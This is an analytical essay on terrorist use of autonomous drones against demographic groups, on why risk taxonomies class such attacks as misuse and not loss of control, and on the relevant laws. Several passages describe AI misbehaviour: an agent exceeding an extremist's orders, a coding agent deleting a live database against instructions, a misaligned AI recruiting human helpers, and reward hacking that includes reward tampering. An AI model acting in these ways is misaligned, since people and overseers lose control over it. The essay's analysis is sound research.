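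Analysts can criticise hype about the threat without thinking the danger is small. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke object to portraying extremists as swift and skilled adopters of new technology. Yet in the introduction to their collection, they warn that jihadists are gaining new capabilities while Western governments pay less attention. The Washington Institute's *Twenty-Five Years After Sept. 11, We’re Losing Sight of the Threat* similarly finds that the United States is safer from catastrophic terrorism but is developing new blind spots.

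The CSIS argument may also become less reassuring over time. Byman and Subrahmanian write that terrorists usually adopt technology once it is on general sale, in wide use, or proven by governments and companies. Autonomous drones do not yet meet those conditions for most groups, but the war in Ukraine is bringing them closer. Even if drones do not transform terrorism overnight, they could still do so within ten years.

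### What should change an assessment?

Waiting for attacks is a slow way to find out whether the danger has grown. In the invented example, autonomy raises the rate of successful attacks from one every ten years to almost one every five. Five years would still have about a 40% chance of passing without a successful attack, compared with about 60% if the rate had not changed. Five quiet years would therefore be weak evidence either way, so analysts need other signs.

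Kallenborn and colleagues suggest that authorities watch for mass purchases of drones, interest in software that manages several at once, and experiments with drones generally. They also want manufacturers and sellers to know when to report a customer. Most people who buy many drones have legitimate reasons, such as farming, filming or putting on light shows, so a single purchase means little without other evidence of violent intent.

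Some developments would justify a much larger change in the assessment. One would be wreckage or code showing that a non-state group's drone had selected a person by itself. Another would be a government supplying autonomous drones to a militia, or an army losing a large stock of them, because either would remove one of the main obstacles to such attacks. The most worrying sign for a particular minority would be a group that had access to drones and also published propaganda calling for attacks on that minority or watched its buildings.

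Failed attacks also matter to the assessment because, as Rassler points out, terrorists return to methods that did not work the first time. Police broke up a plot against transatlantic flights in 2006, and in 2015 Islamic State's affiliate in Egypt used what was probably the same general idea to destroy a Russian airliner, killing 224 people. A drone attack on a religious festival that failed for a technical reason should therefore raise the estimate of the threat more than one the attacker never seriously prepared.

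Analysts should be equally ready to lower an estimate. If groups that could obtain autonomous drones kept choosing piloted ones, it would suggest that autonomy offered them less than its critics fear. Repeated failures by well-equipped attackers would also support a lower estimate, as would a sponsor cutting off supplies. Better protection at places of worship could reduce the success rate of attacks even if extremists' intentions stayed the same.

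## Why is it classed as misuse and not as loss of control?

Researchers class a terrorist drone attack on a demographic group as misuse because the drone does what its operator wants, and the operator wants the harm. Even if software finds the victims, a person has decided to kill them. In a typical loss of control scenario, nobody wants what the AI system is doing and nobody can easily stop it.

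An attack with an autonomous drone is classed as misuse because the attacker chooses the kind of victim, the place and the time. The drone can seem to be acting on its own because it picks the particular person it strikes, but it does so as part of the attacker's plan. If the software works better, the result matches that plan more closely.

A small drone also lacks most of the abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several, including hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and defeating attempts to regain control. A small quadcopter can kill people, but its battery usually lasts less than an hour, and it can't recharge itself or build more drones.

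### How the main classifications sort risks

Researchers at Google DeepMind sort AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. They describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer".
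- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". They use "knowingly" loosely, to mean that the cause lies in the system or its training. The system need not be aware of anything.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm because it lacks some ability or piece of information.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

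A terrorist drone attack is closest to misuse, but it doesn't fit the researchers' definition perfectly. If a group writes its own software, it is both the developer and the user, so the developer intended the harm. If the group has obtained an army's weapon, the developer meant it to kill people, though not the people the group attacks. The definition works best for a company whose customers abuse its chatbot, which is the kind of case the researchers had in mind. They also set out to cover only harm on a scale that affects humanity, and an attack on one congregation would fall well short of that.

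Their reason for having the category still applies, because the bad intent comes from a human in all these cases. They write that a single person can already use a car as a weapon and may in future be able to use a fleet of cars, an example close to the drone scenario.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using something, such as an AI system, "to intentionally cause harm". This definition does not depend on what the developer wanted, so it can cover a home-made drone. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, and requires AI systems to be "outside of anyone's control". A drone that a terrorist controls does not meet that condition, even if his victims and the police have little or no control over it.

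The experts cover only general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. They leave out narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, such as recognising people in video. This is probably why their chapter on malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but not drones. If a chatbot helped to write the drone's software, the chatbot's part would be within their scope.

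*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brings many such schemes together. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the AI goes into use. In the drone attack, a human causes the harm intentionally, after the AI has gone into use.

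The drone attack is classed as misuse because it serves the terrorists' goal rather than one of the AI system's own. Intent alone does not separate the two cases, because Slattery and colleagues count harm as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and harm caused by an AI system pursuing its own aims can meet that standard too.

They also sort risks by the type of harm. They list lethal autonomous weapons under "malicious actors and misuse", and AI that pursues its own goals under a separate group for safety failures. A third group covers discrimination, including software that works less well for some people than others. The biased software that Human Rights Watch fears would belong there, whereas sending a drone to kill dark-skinned people would count as misuse. The victims might be the same in both cases, so their ethnicity doesn't determine the category.

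Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI systems is a simplification. They put about a fifth of the risks in an "other" category because the cause was unclear or lay in how people and AI systems interacted. They have not formally tested whether outsiders using the scheme would sort new risks consistently.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) places drones under misuse, citing fears that better drones, navigation and target recognition could lead to mobile improvised bombs. Its example of an accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings.

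"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" argues that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a third kind, structural risk. Its example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one well-known but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. Nobody had misused the railways, and they had worked as intended.

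The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a more recent classification in November. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has one category for "misuse and criminal risks" and another for "catastrophic and existential risks", which mainly involve loss of control and related dangers. It leaves out military uses of AI.

| Classification | A group attacks people with drones | An AI system acts against everyone's wishes |
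|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, if general-purpose AI is involved | Malfunction, including loss of control |
| Slattery and colleagues | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and criminal risks | Catastrophic and existential risks, if the harm is widespread and hard to reverse |

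All five schemes separate the two cases, but they are not independent. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2019 article and the Google DeepMind paper, and the MIT researchers adapted their scheme from earlier ones. The agreement shows that the distinction is standard in the field, but not that it is right.

### Broader meanings of loss of control

Some researchers use "loss of control" much more broadly. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper about AI agents built on language models, treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as three kinds of loss of control. It defines an agent as out of control whenever the agent does something outside the set of acceptable actions, whatever the reason. An agent that helped a terrorist would therefore count as both misuse and loss of control. But the paper still separates harm that begins with a malicious request from harm that doesn't, so the disagreement is mostly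 about terminology.

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning, even among specialists. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". In its loosest sense, the term covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control therefore depends on whose goals are considered, so one group can have it while another loses it in the same situation. They add that people can lose control without an AI system gaining any.

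By this definition, a terrorist whose drones hit a mosque is in control, and the worshippers, who wanted to pray safely, have lost some control. That fairly describes what happens to them, but it would be equally true if the attacker had used a rifle. Unlike the narrower meaning, this definition therefore can't show whether the AI did anything its operator did not want.

### Three tests

These classifications are based on three questions about the particular case. "Operator" here means the person or group directing the AI system.

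- Who intended the harm? Shah and colleagues ask which actor has bad intent, and Slattery and colleagues ask whether the cause was a human or an AI system.
- Would an AI that follows its operator's wishes perfectly prevent the harm? This question comes from the idea of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI system aligned, roughly speaking, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. If perfect obedience would have prevented the harm, something was wrong with the AI. If the harm would have happened anyway, the cause lies elsewhere, often in the wishes themselves.
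- Would stopping the people end the danger? Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whose behaviour would have to change for the risk to fall. It may be a malicious person or a careless engineer, but in structural cases changing one person's behaviour makes almost no difference.

The table applies the questions to four invented cases.

| Case | Who intended the harm? | Would perfect obedience prevent it? | Would stopping the people end the danger? | Class |
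|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group sends drones against a congregation | The group | No, it would help the attack succeed | Yes, if police stop them before launch | Misuse |
| A survey drone injures people through a fault | Nobody | Yes, if the fault is in the AI; no, if a rotor breaks | Yes, if the company stops flying the drone | Accident |
| An AI system directs drones against everyone's wishes | No person | Yes | No, the system could carry on without them | Misalignment, and loss of control if nobody can readily regain it |
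| Two states' automated forces escalate a clash | Neither state wanted a wider war | Not necessarily, since each force may be doing what its own side wants | Only if both sides stop | Structural risk |

No single question is enough to classify every case. Questions about intent and obedience don't distinguish the survey drone with faulty software from the AI system that defies everyone. The difference is that the company can ground its drone, while arresting the AI system's developers might not stop the system. Perfect obedience would not reliably prevent either the attack on the congregation or the clash between states, but these two cases differ in intent, because only the attack has a culprit who wanted people to die.

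Whether arresting the attackers protects the congregation depends on timing. If police arrest them after autonomous drones have taken off, the drones may still strike. The danger then lasts until someone brings the drones down or their batteries run out, so the emergency is much shorter than one caused by an AI system that nobody can shut off.

#### Negligence

Someone may still be to blame for the harm the survey drone caused, even if nobody intended it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking system. They feared that overly sensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

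Some people therefore want a separate category for negligence, between accident and misuse. The issue came up in an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival). Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied there that calling something an accident doesn't necessarily excuse anyone. He pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. A survey company that skipped safety checks would also deserve blame, but it would not belong in the same class as a terrorist, because it never wanted to hurt anyone.

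#### Pressure on both sides

In the clash between states, each government may be acting sensibly from its own point of view. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. If the other side reasons the same way, competition can push both towards forces that react faster than their leaders can think, and replacing one general would not remove that pressure.

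Terrorism also has structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that people who talk about misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. Arresting a cell ends its plot, but the arms race that made drones cheap continues, and governments still supply militias. It is therefore reasonable to class a particular attack as misuse and still look for structural causes of the wider threat.

### Aligned with whom?

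An AI system can be perfectly aligned with its user and still do serious harm to other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the people whose goals an AI system is supposed to share its "alignment target", which might be the user, the designers or all of humanity. If the target is only the user, the system gives no weight to anyone else's interests. In the attack on the congregation, the alignment target includes the attackers but not the worshippers.

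The two philosophers worry that if an AI were better than humans at virtually every mental task, whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. But the basic point applies to any machine that serves its owner well.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see a solution in principle. If the alignment target included everyone whose interests matter morally, an aligned system would not help one person massacre others. In practice, this would do little to protect the congregation, because terrorists who write or adapt their own software choose the alignment target themselves.

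The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "misalignment" in its glossary as a tendency to conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By this definition, a terrorist's drone is misaligned with society even though it is aligned with its user. But if conflict with society were enough, almost every case of misuse would also be misalignment, and the term could no longer be used to distinguish a dangerous person from a faulty machine. That is a good reason to reserve it for AI systems whose aims neither their developers nor their users intended.

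Poor alignment can even protect people, because an attacker can't carry out a plan with drones that don't follow it. But this protection may be weak, because an attacker with many drones might succeed even if half of them failed. Russell told Crowder that a weapon like the one in "Slaughterbots" would need to be only 90% reliable, and that even 50% would be fine.

### When a model refuses

Many AI models refuse some of their users' requests, because companies train them to be harmless as well as helpful and honest. If a terrorist asks a chatbot to write software that picks out members of a minority and it refuses, it has followed the company's wishes but not the user's. Whether it was obedient therefore depends on whether the company or the user counts as its operator.

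In this test, the operator is the person directing the attack. The chatbot helped prevent the harm by disobeying him. Perfect obedience would not have protected the congregation, so the answer in the table is still "no". If the chatbot had agreed, the attack would still be misuse, but the company's training would also have failed. The Google DeepMind definition refers to the developer's intent, which is awkward to apply to home-made drones but useful here, because it covers a customer who gets a product to do something its maker tried to prevent.

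The remedies for misuse and loss of control also overlap. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is an alignment technique, so some alignment work helps against misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nevertheless argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely overall. A more helpful and honest model is also more useful to anyone who gets past its refusals, and people with bad aims can train their own models with the same methods. The developers of constitutional AI, one such method, acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

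This argument is about likely effects, and nobody has measured whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. It also concerns models that people can ask for help. A recognition program that attackers run themselves, without a company's involvement, would have nothing to make it refuse.

### The Skynet misunderstanding

A senior US defence official told Russell that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet. This addressed loss of control, but Russell was worried about what people would do with the weapons. By his account the official spoke "with a straight face", and Russell concluded that if someone in that position had misunderstood the warning, probably everyone else had too.

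The official may have been right about Skynet without answering Russell's concern. A terrorist's drones would be dangerous because they carried out his orders, unlike Skynet, which in the *Terminator* films turns on the people who built it. Russell feared how many people such weapons could kill. Once people hand the decision to kill to a machine, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". A useful reply would have addressed who might get the weapons, how many they could launch and what could stop them.

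Campaigners contributed to the confusion with the 2015 open letter, which asked for a ban on weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The phrase sounds like a warning about loss of control, but in the debate on weapons law, human control means a person's ability to judge, limit and stop a particular use of force. An attacker can give up that ability and still carry out the massacre he intends.

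Some of the same people were also known for warning about AI takeover. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had already said publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Russell later argued in *Human Compatible* (2019), as Chin and colleagues summarise it, that the central challenge of advanced AI is aligning machines' objectives with human values. His two views don't contradict each other, but a listener who knows one can easily mistake the other for it.

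### What the sorting is for

Shah and colleagues sort risks by cause because different causes call for different remedies. Addressing misuse means keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, catching those people, and protecting their likely victims. In the drone scenario, this involves restricting access to weapons and software, policing, and defending the places under threat. Addressing misalignment and loss of control means giving the AI system the right goals and overseeing it closely in case that fails. The researchers compare this oversight to how a security team treats an insider it does not trust.

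Choosing the wrong category could waste money or make matters worse. If a government treated terrorist drones as a loss-of-control problem, it might fund research that makes drones follow instructions more reliably, which would help any attacker who got hold of the results. If it treated a rogue AI system as a case of misuse, police could arrest everyone who built the system and leave it running.

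The remedies overlap. Shah and colleagues state that their areas are "not a categorization" because an event can belong to more than one. Their example is a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it escape from its developer. In such cases, they advise combining the measures for each area.

Misuse and loss of control also need different kinds of evidence. Kempkey and colleagues treat terrorism and loss of control as separate hypotheses. They apply their formula for expected harm to terrorism, but judge loss of control too speculative for it because any figures would give "false precision". For loss of control, they instead ask whether each step leading to it is plausible, whether these wars add to the danger that great powers already create, and how bad the result would be.

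The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction to help governments set priorities. It counts misuse among the risks already causing harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It recommends a fast response to harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and testing before release where the damage could be vast and irreversible. Terrorist drone attacks on demographic groups don't fit neatly into either category, because they have so far been rare and the largest attacks people fear have never happened. But police and security services already know a good deal about the people who attempt them.

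### Does the distinction matter to the victims?

The harm to a worshipper killed by a drone is the same whether a terrorist or an AI system sent it. Some people conclude that the distinction is a matter for specialists, and that the public needs to know that AI may kill them whether or not it works as designed. They are right about much of what follows an attack, because the wounded need the same treatment and the bereaved need the same help in either case. Neither should have to wait for experts to agree on a category.

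The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters more to the people who might be attacked. If someone has threatened a mosque, its leaders can call the police, change how people enter the building or move an outdoor event inside, but they can do nothing about the alignment of an AI system. If they are told only that they face "AI risk", they can't tell which situation they are in.

Intent also determines whether the fear spreads to the rest of the group. If a faulty survey drone fell on a Pride parade, gay people in other cities would have no reason to think they would be attacked next.

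Finally, the classification affects who is held responsible for the deaths. If an armed group blamed its software for a massacre, investigators would need to find out what the group had told the drones to do. If the drones had killed the people they were sent to kill, the software would not excuse the group and would be evidence against it.

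## Could such an attack also involve loss of control?

It could, but most attacks that seem to involve loss of control would do so only in the sense used in weapons law. If a terrorist launches an autonomous drone that nobody can recall, no human controls that weapon any longer. But the drone is still doing what the terrorist sent it to do, and AI safety researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for AI systems that have escaped everyone's control.

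### Two meanings of control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, worries about "loss of human control over the use of force". Its definition of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) doesn't require AI. The definition covers landmines, but not software that only keeps a weapon locked on a target a person has chosen.

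Landmines show how different the two meanings of "loss of control" are. A soldier who buries a mine can't control who later steps on it, and he may be dead by then, but a minefield is not an AI system that has escaped its developers. Conversely, an AI system could copy itself to computers its developers can't reach, with no weapon involved.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by government experts in Geneva, proposes what human control of an autonomous weapon should require. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They should also limit where and how long it operates, and either be able to switch it off in time or make sure it disables itself. The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group, but there is still no agreement on how much control is enough, according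 to the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*.

A terrorist who flies each drone himself, watches each victim on a screen and can stop at any moment has full control in this sense, even though he is carrying out a massacre. The ICRC treats misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds the possible misuse of anti-personnel autonomous weapons by armed groups and terrorists to its concerns about how soldiers would use them.

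Other fields have their own meanings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found several in aviation and defence, and also compared the definitions in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report*. An autonomous drone that its operator can't recall meets some of these definitions and not others:

| Where the term is used | What it can mean | Does the drone count? |
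|---|---|---|
| Weapons law | Nobody can judge, limit or stop a particular use of force | Yes |
| Aviation | A remote pilot can't command the aircraft | Yes, if it was supposed to obey a pilot |
| Defence | An enemy gains control of an autonomous weapon | Only if someone else takes it over |
| EU code of practice | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not normally, because the code covers general-purpose AI |
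| *International AI Safety Report* | General-purpose AI is outside anyone's control, with no clear way back | No |

A headline about "loss of control" of a drone could therefore refer to a broken radio link, a hijacking or a legal argument.

### Mixed cases

Some attacks would involve both a malicious person and an AI system doing something that person did not want. How they are classified still depends on what people intended, whether the harm would have happened even if the system had obeyed, and whether stopping the people would end the danger.

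#### The drones hit people the attacker did not mean to kill

If a terrorist sends autonomous drones to kill Muslims and they kill Sikhs instead, the software has made a mistake, but the attack is still misuse because the terrorist sent the drones to kill people. Similarly, under English criminal law, someone who shoots at one person and kills another can still be guilty of murder.

The attacker might also change his mind after launch but be unable to recall the drones. He would then have lost control over the weapon in the legal sense, although the victims would be the people he had meant to kill. A terrorist attack on civilians is illegal whether or not the drones can be recalled, but soldiers could break the law by using a weapon that nobody can call off. The ICRC considers this probably unlawful if circumstances are likely to change enough to make the strike illegal.

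Weapons that strike without a person choosing the target have long killed people nobody meant to hit. Anti-personnel landmines did so much indiscriminate harm that many governments banned them. A terrorist's autonomous drone could also kill people the terrorist didn't mean to target, but this remains hypothetical.

#### An AI agent goes further than the attacker asked

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose an extremist tells one to frighten a congregation by flying drones over its building, and the agent instead flies them into the crowd. Using the agent to frighten the congregation is misuse. The injuries also involve misalignment if the agent was pursuing an aim that neither the extremist nor the agent's developer intended, though the extremist would still deserve blame for starting the attack. The incident becomes loss of control only if nobody can readily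 stop the agent.

Agents have exceeded their instructions in less violent settings. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped an entire live database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. They think this could count as loss of control under the EU's wording, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because regaining control was simple. The incident doesn't show how often an agent would exceed an attacker's instructions.

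Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, with economic cost as a proxy for both. The mildest degree, "deviation", covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion and cause "some harm or inconvenience". An attack in which an agent killed 50 worshippers would probably count as a deviation. Economic cost may be a useful measure for power cuts, but it is a poor one for attacks whose main harm is death and fear.

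An attacker might want an AI system to escape control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss of control can result from deliberate design, although it covers only the unintended kind. If an attacker released an agent to harm a minority and made sure that nobody could stop it, including himself, the attack would be both misuse and loss of control. This scenario is the clearest overlap between the two, but it is conjecture.

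#### A misaligned AI system takes over drones or recruits people

The idea that a misaligned AI system could organise a drone attack is also conjecture, although researchers have looked for some of the abilities it would need. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to replicate without help. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely.

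The evidence was broadest for deception. The two available studies on replication had conflicting results. No study was rated highly for how closely it matched real-world conditions. The reviewers covered AI systems available up to mid-2025, so their findings may understate what newer systems can do. Kempkey and colleagues describe two more recent security incidents, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute and by OpenAI, as cases of loss of control.

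A misaligned AI system that tried to use drones would still face practical obstacles. According to Kempkey and colleagues, AI agents can already break into computer systems with minimal human involvement, but they are least capable at carrying out plans in the physical world. Such a system might therefore look for human helpers.

If the helpers knew they were taking part in a massacre, the attack would be misuse as well as misalignment. Arresting them would stop that attack, but the AI system could still recruit others. If they thought they were setting up a light show, no person would have intended the harm.

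An AI system pursuing its own aims seems unlikely to have a reason to choose victims by religion or ethnicity. But if it needed violent helpers, it might recruit extremists by offering them an attack on a group they already hated. The motive for targeting that group would then come from its recruits.

### Could the software behave unpredictably?

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons. Developers cannot test for every situation, and Colijn and Podar argue that diplomats put too much faith in testing and human oversight. Two of the problems they describe come from research on AI in general.

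Reward hacking happens when an AI system raises the score its developers use to measure success without doing what they wanted. In Colijn and Podar's example, a weapon is meant to reduce enemy presence and is scored on how little gunfire it detects. It starts attacking building sites and firework displays because they are noisy.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system performs well in training but has learned a different aim from the intended one, and the difference shows only in new conditions. For example, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements might start following aid convoys.

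Both examples are invented, as are all the paper's scenarios. Experiments have found some evidence of the underlying problems, but in general-purpose AI rather than weapons. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for each problem as "weakly plausible". In the reward hacking studies, some models went from simple cheating to tampering directly with their own reward, though rarely.

Neither problem applies neatly to the software a small group would be most likely to use. Developers train a basic recognition program on labelled pictures and then leave it unchanged. The program doesn't plan or try to earn a score during an attack, so it can't find a new way to raise one. It can learn the wrong cue from its training pictures and fail in a new place, which resembles goal misgeneralisation. But because the program only labels camera images, it is simpler to call this a recognition error.

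A more relevant problem for such software is degradation, Colijn and Podar's term for a program becoming less accurate because the world has changed since its training. A program that recognises soldiers, for instance, may do worse after an army changes its uniforms. A terrorist's drones could make more mistakes for the same reason without pursuing any aim of their own.

The paper also describes a "stop button problem", in which a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall because returning would conflict with its objective. A cheap drone that doesn't respond to a recall has more likely lost its radio link. Victims would be in equal danger, but only the weapon in the paper's scenario would be resisting control.

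These distinctions would matter less if a group gave a general-purpose AI agent a broad aim and let it direct the drones. The agent would have to work out how to achieve the aim, which would leave far more room for reward hacking and misunderstood goals.

### Could smaller wars make loss of control more likely?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars other than those between great powers could increase the danger by encouraging people to rely on AI systems that nobody has properly tested. They are mainly concerned with AI in military command, logistics and intelligence, rather than the software on a single drone. They describe three ways this could happen:

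- Pressure to deploy: leaders who are short of time and resources may fear defeat more than an unreliable AI system. But they might also become more cautious, because a failure in wartime could be disastrous, and making a system safe may not cost much performance.
- Greater powers: in a long war, a weakened government may let AI systems do the work of missing officials, with access to sensitive information and permission to act without approval. This need not happen if people keep the ability to overrule the systems, and AI might even make institutions stronger by improving records and reducing corruption.
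- Difficulty of stopping a failure: outsiders may not notice that an AI system has gone wrong, be able to prove that it caused the harm, or have safe access to shut it down. Satellite images and other public information could make the first of these easier.

The last point is the most relevant to attacks on minorities in war zones. If an AI agent exceeded its orders in a place as closed as northern Rakhine or El Fasher, investigators would struggle to find out, let alone stop it.

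The researchers don't quantify any of this. To do so, they would need to know how often war leads to hasty use of AI, how often the systems involved are misaligned, and how much harm would follow. There is very little evidence on how conflict affects any of these, and a few recent incidents aren't enough to base estimates on.

They are also unsure whether smaller wars add much to the pressure that competition over AI already creates. They consider the link to loss of control unsettled and call it a priority for further work. Anyone assessing the risk of a terrorist drone attack would therefore do better to treat that link as a separate question than to add an invented amount to the estimate.

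### Are autonomous weapons a test for governing advanced AI?

Some campaigners think that agreeing rules for autonomous weapons would be good practice for governing much more capable AI. In both cases, the machines' behaviour is hard to predict, rivals who fear falling behind have a reason to cut corners on safety, and governments have to cooperate despite military secrecy. The institutions needed to manage advanced AI will take time to build, so the campaigners want to start by regulating weapons that are unpopular and have few powerful defenders.

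They also point out that AI systems can be dangerous early on because they work badly, and later because they work well. This applies to demographic targeting, where poor recognition software endangers bystanders and good software endangers the targeted group.

The main objection is that the two problems need different remedies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites proposals to ban autonomous weapons from operating independently of humans, agree on levels of autonomy and make governments more open about what their weapons can do. These rules would limit what commanders hand over to machines, but they would not give a highly capable AI system the right aims or reveal that it was deceiving its developers.

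Advanced AI would also be harder to restrict. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that proposals for AI arms control often focus on narrow, well-defined abilities because broad bans on software are so hard to verify. A treaty can single out a type of weapon, but an army and a business may use the same general-purpose AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers this the most important barrier to cooperation, because limiting military AI would also mean limiting economic AI, at great cost.

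Another difference is that governments could learn from the use of chemical weapons before agreeing on rules. Armies used the weapons on a large scale in 1915, governments banned their use in 1925, and a comprehensive treaty followed in 1993. *The Tragedy of Productivity* assumes that rules for AI powerful enough to transform society would have to be in place before anyone deployed it, and conjectures that there would be less time to agree on them.

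These objections are convincing against adapting a weapons treaty to advanced AI, but weaker against the idea that governments need practice in negotiating limits and checking that others respect them. So far, that practice has gone badly. The ICRC (2026) regretted that, after more than a dozen years of talks, governments failed in November 2026 to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

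According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), much of the deadlock comes from the phrase "meaningful human control", which governments insist on using to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. A treaty against "loss of control" could have the same problem, since specialists have not agreed on what that means either.

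## Which laws and security measures address it?

Killing people with a drone is murder, whether a pilot or a program chose the victims. Beyond ordinary criminal law, governments have rules meant to keep drones away from terrorists, powers that let police stop a drone in flight, and funds to protect likely targets. Many of these measures place duties only on governments or suppliers:

| Measure | Binds terrorists? | Binds suppliers? | Binds governments? |
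|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolutions on arming terrorists | Only through national law | Only through national law | Yes, though parts are advice |
| Berlin Memorandum and Abu Dhabi guiding principles | No | No | No, they are advice |
| Future rules from the Geneva talks | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Terrorism and hate crime law | Yes | Yes, if they knowingly help | They enforce it |
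| Genocide Convention | Yes, once a court has jurisdiction | Yes, if they are complicit | Yes |
| Drone identification and flight rules | Yes, but they have little reason to comply | Yes | They enforce them |
| Counter-drone powers | No | No | Yes, they limit what police may do |

### Keeping drones from terrorists

In August 2017 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2370 on keeping weapons from terrorists. It names drones and their components among the items states should stop terrorists from getting. The underlying duty comes from resolution 1373, adopted after the September 11 attacks, which obliges every state to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists. Much of the rest of resolution 2370 urges governments to act but does not compel them.

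Security Council obligations bind governments rather than drone sellers, so governments have to extend them to sellers through export controls and criminal law. A seller who knowingly supplies a terrorist then breaks national law. Since 2023, China, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, has forbidden exporters to sell civilian drones abroad if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use them for terrorism or military purposes. That rule can stop a careless bulk sale, but it does little about a single drone that someone buys over the counter and later uses in an attack.

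Two other documents offer advice that governments are not legally required to follow. In 2019 the Global Counterterrorism Forum, an informal group of about 30 members, endorsed the Berlin Memorandum, which recommends that governments assess their weak points, share information and plan their response to terrorist drones. In December 2023 the Security Council's counter-terrorism committee adopted the Abu Dhabi guiding principles on the same subject, whose full title describes them as non-binding. Both documents may help a government that has no drone policy to write one.

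The binding rules have failed most clearly where the supplier is a government. The Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis in 2015, but Iran kept helping them build up their drones. Darfur has been under a UN arms embargo since 2004, yet foreign drone technology reached the RSF. The United Arab Emirates denies arming the group. The heaviest death tolls from drone attacks by non-state groups have come from groups with government backing, so better enforcement against governments would probably save more lives than another set of principles.

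### The Geneva decision

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

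The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty about war. In a civil war in a member country, its rules can formally bind armed groups as well as the government's army. They do not cover an extremist who attacks a parade in a country at peace.

#### Would a treaty keep the weapons from terrorists?

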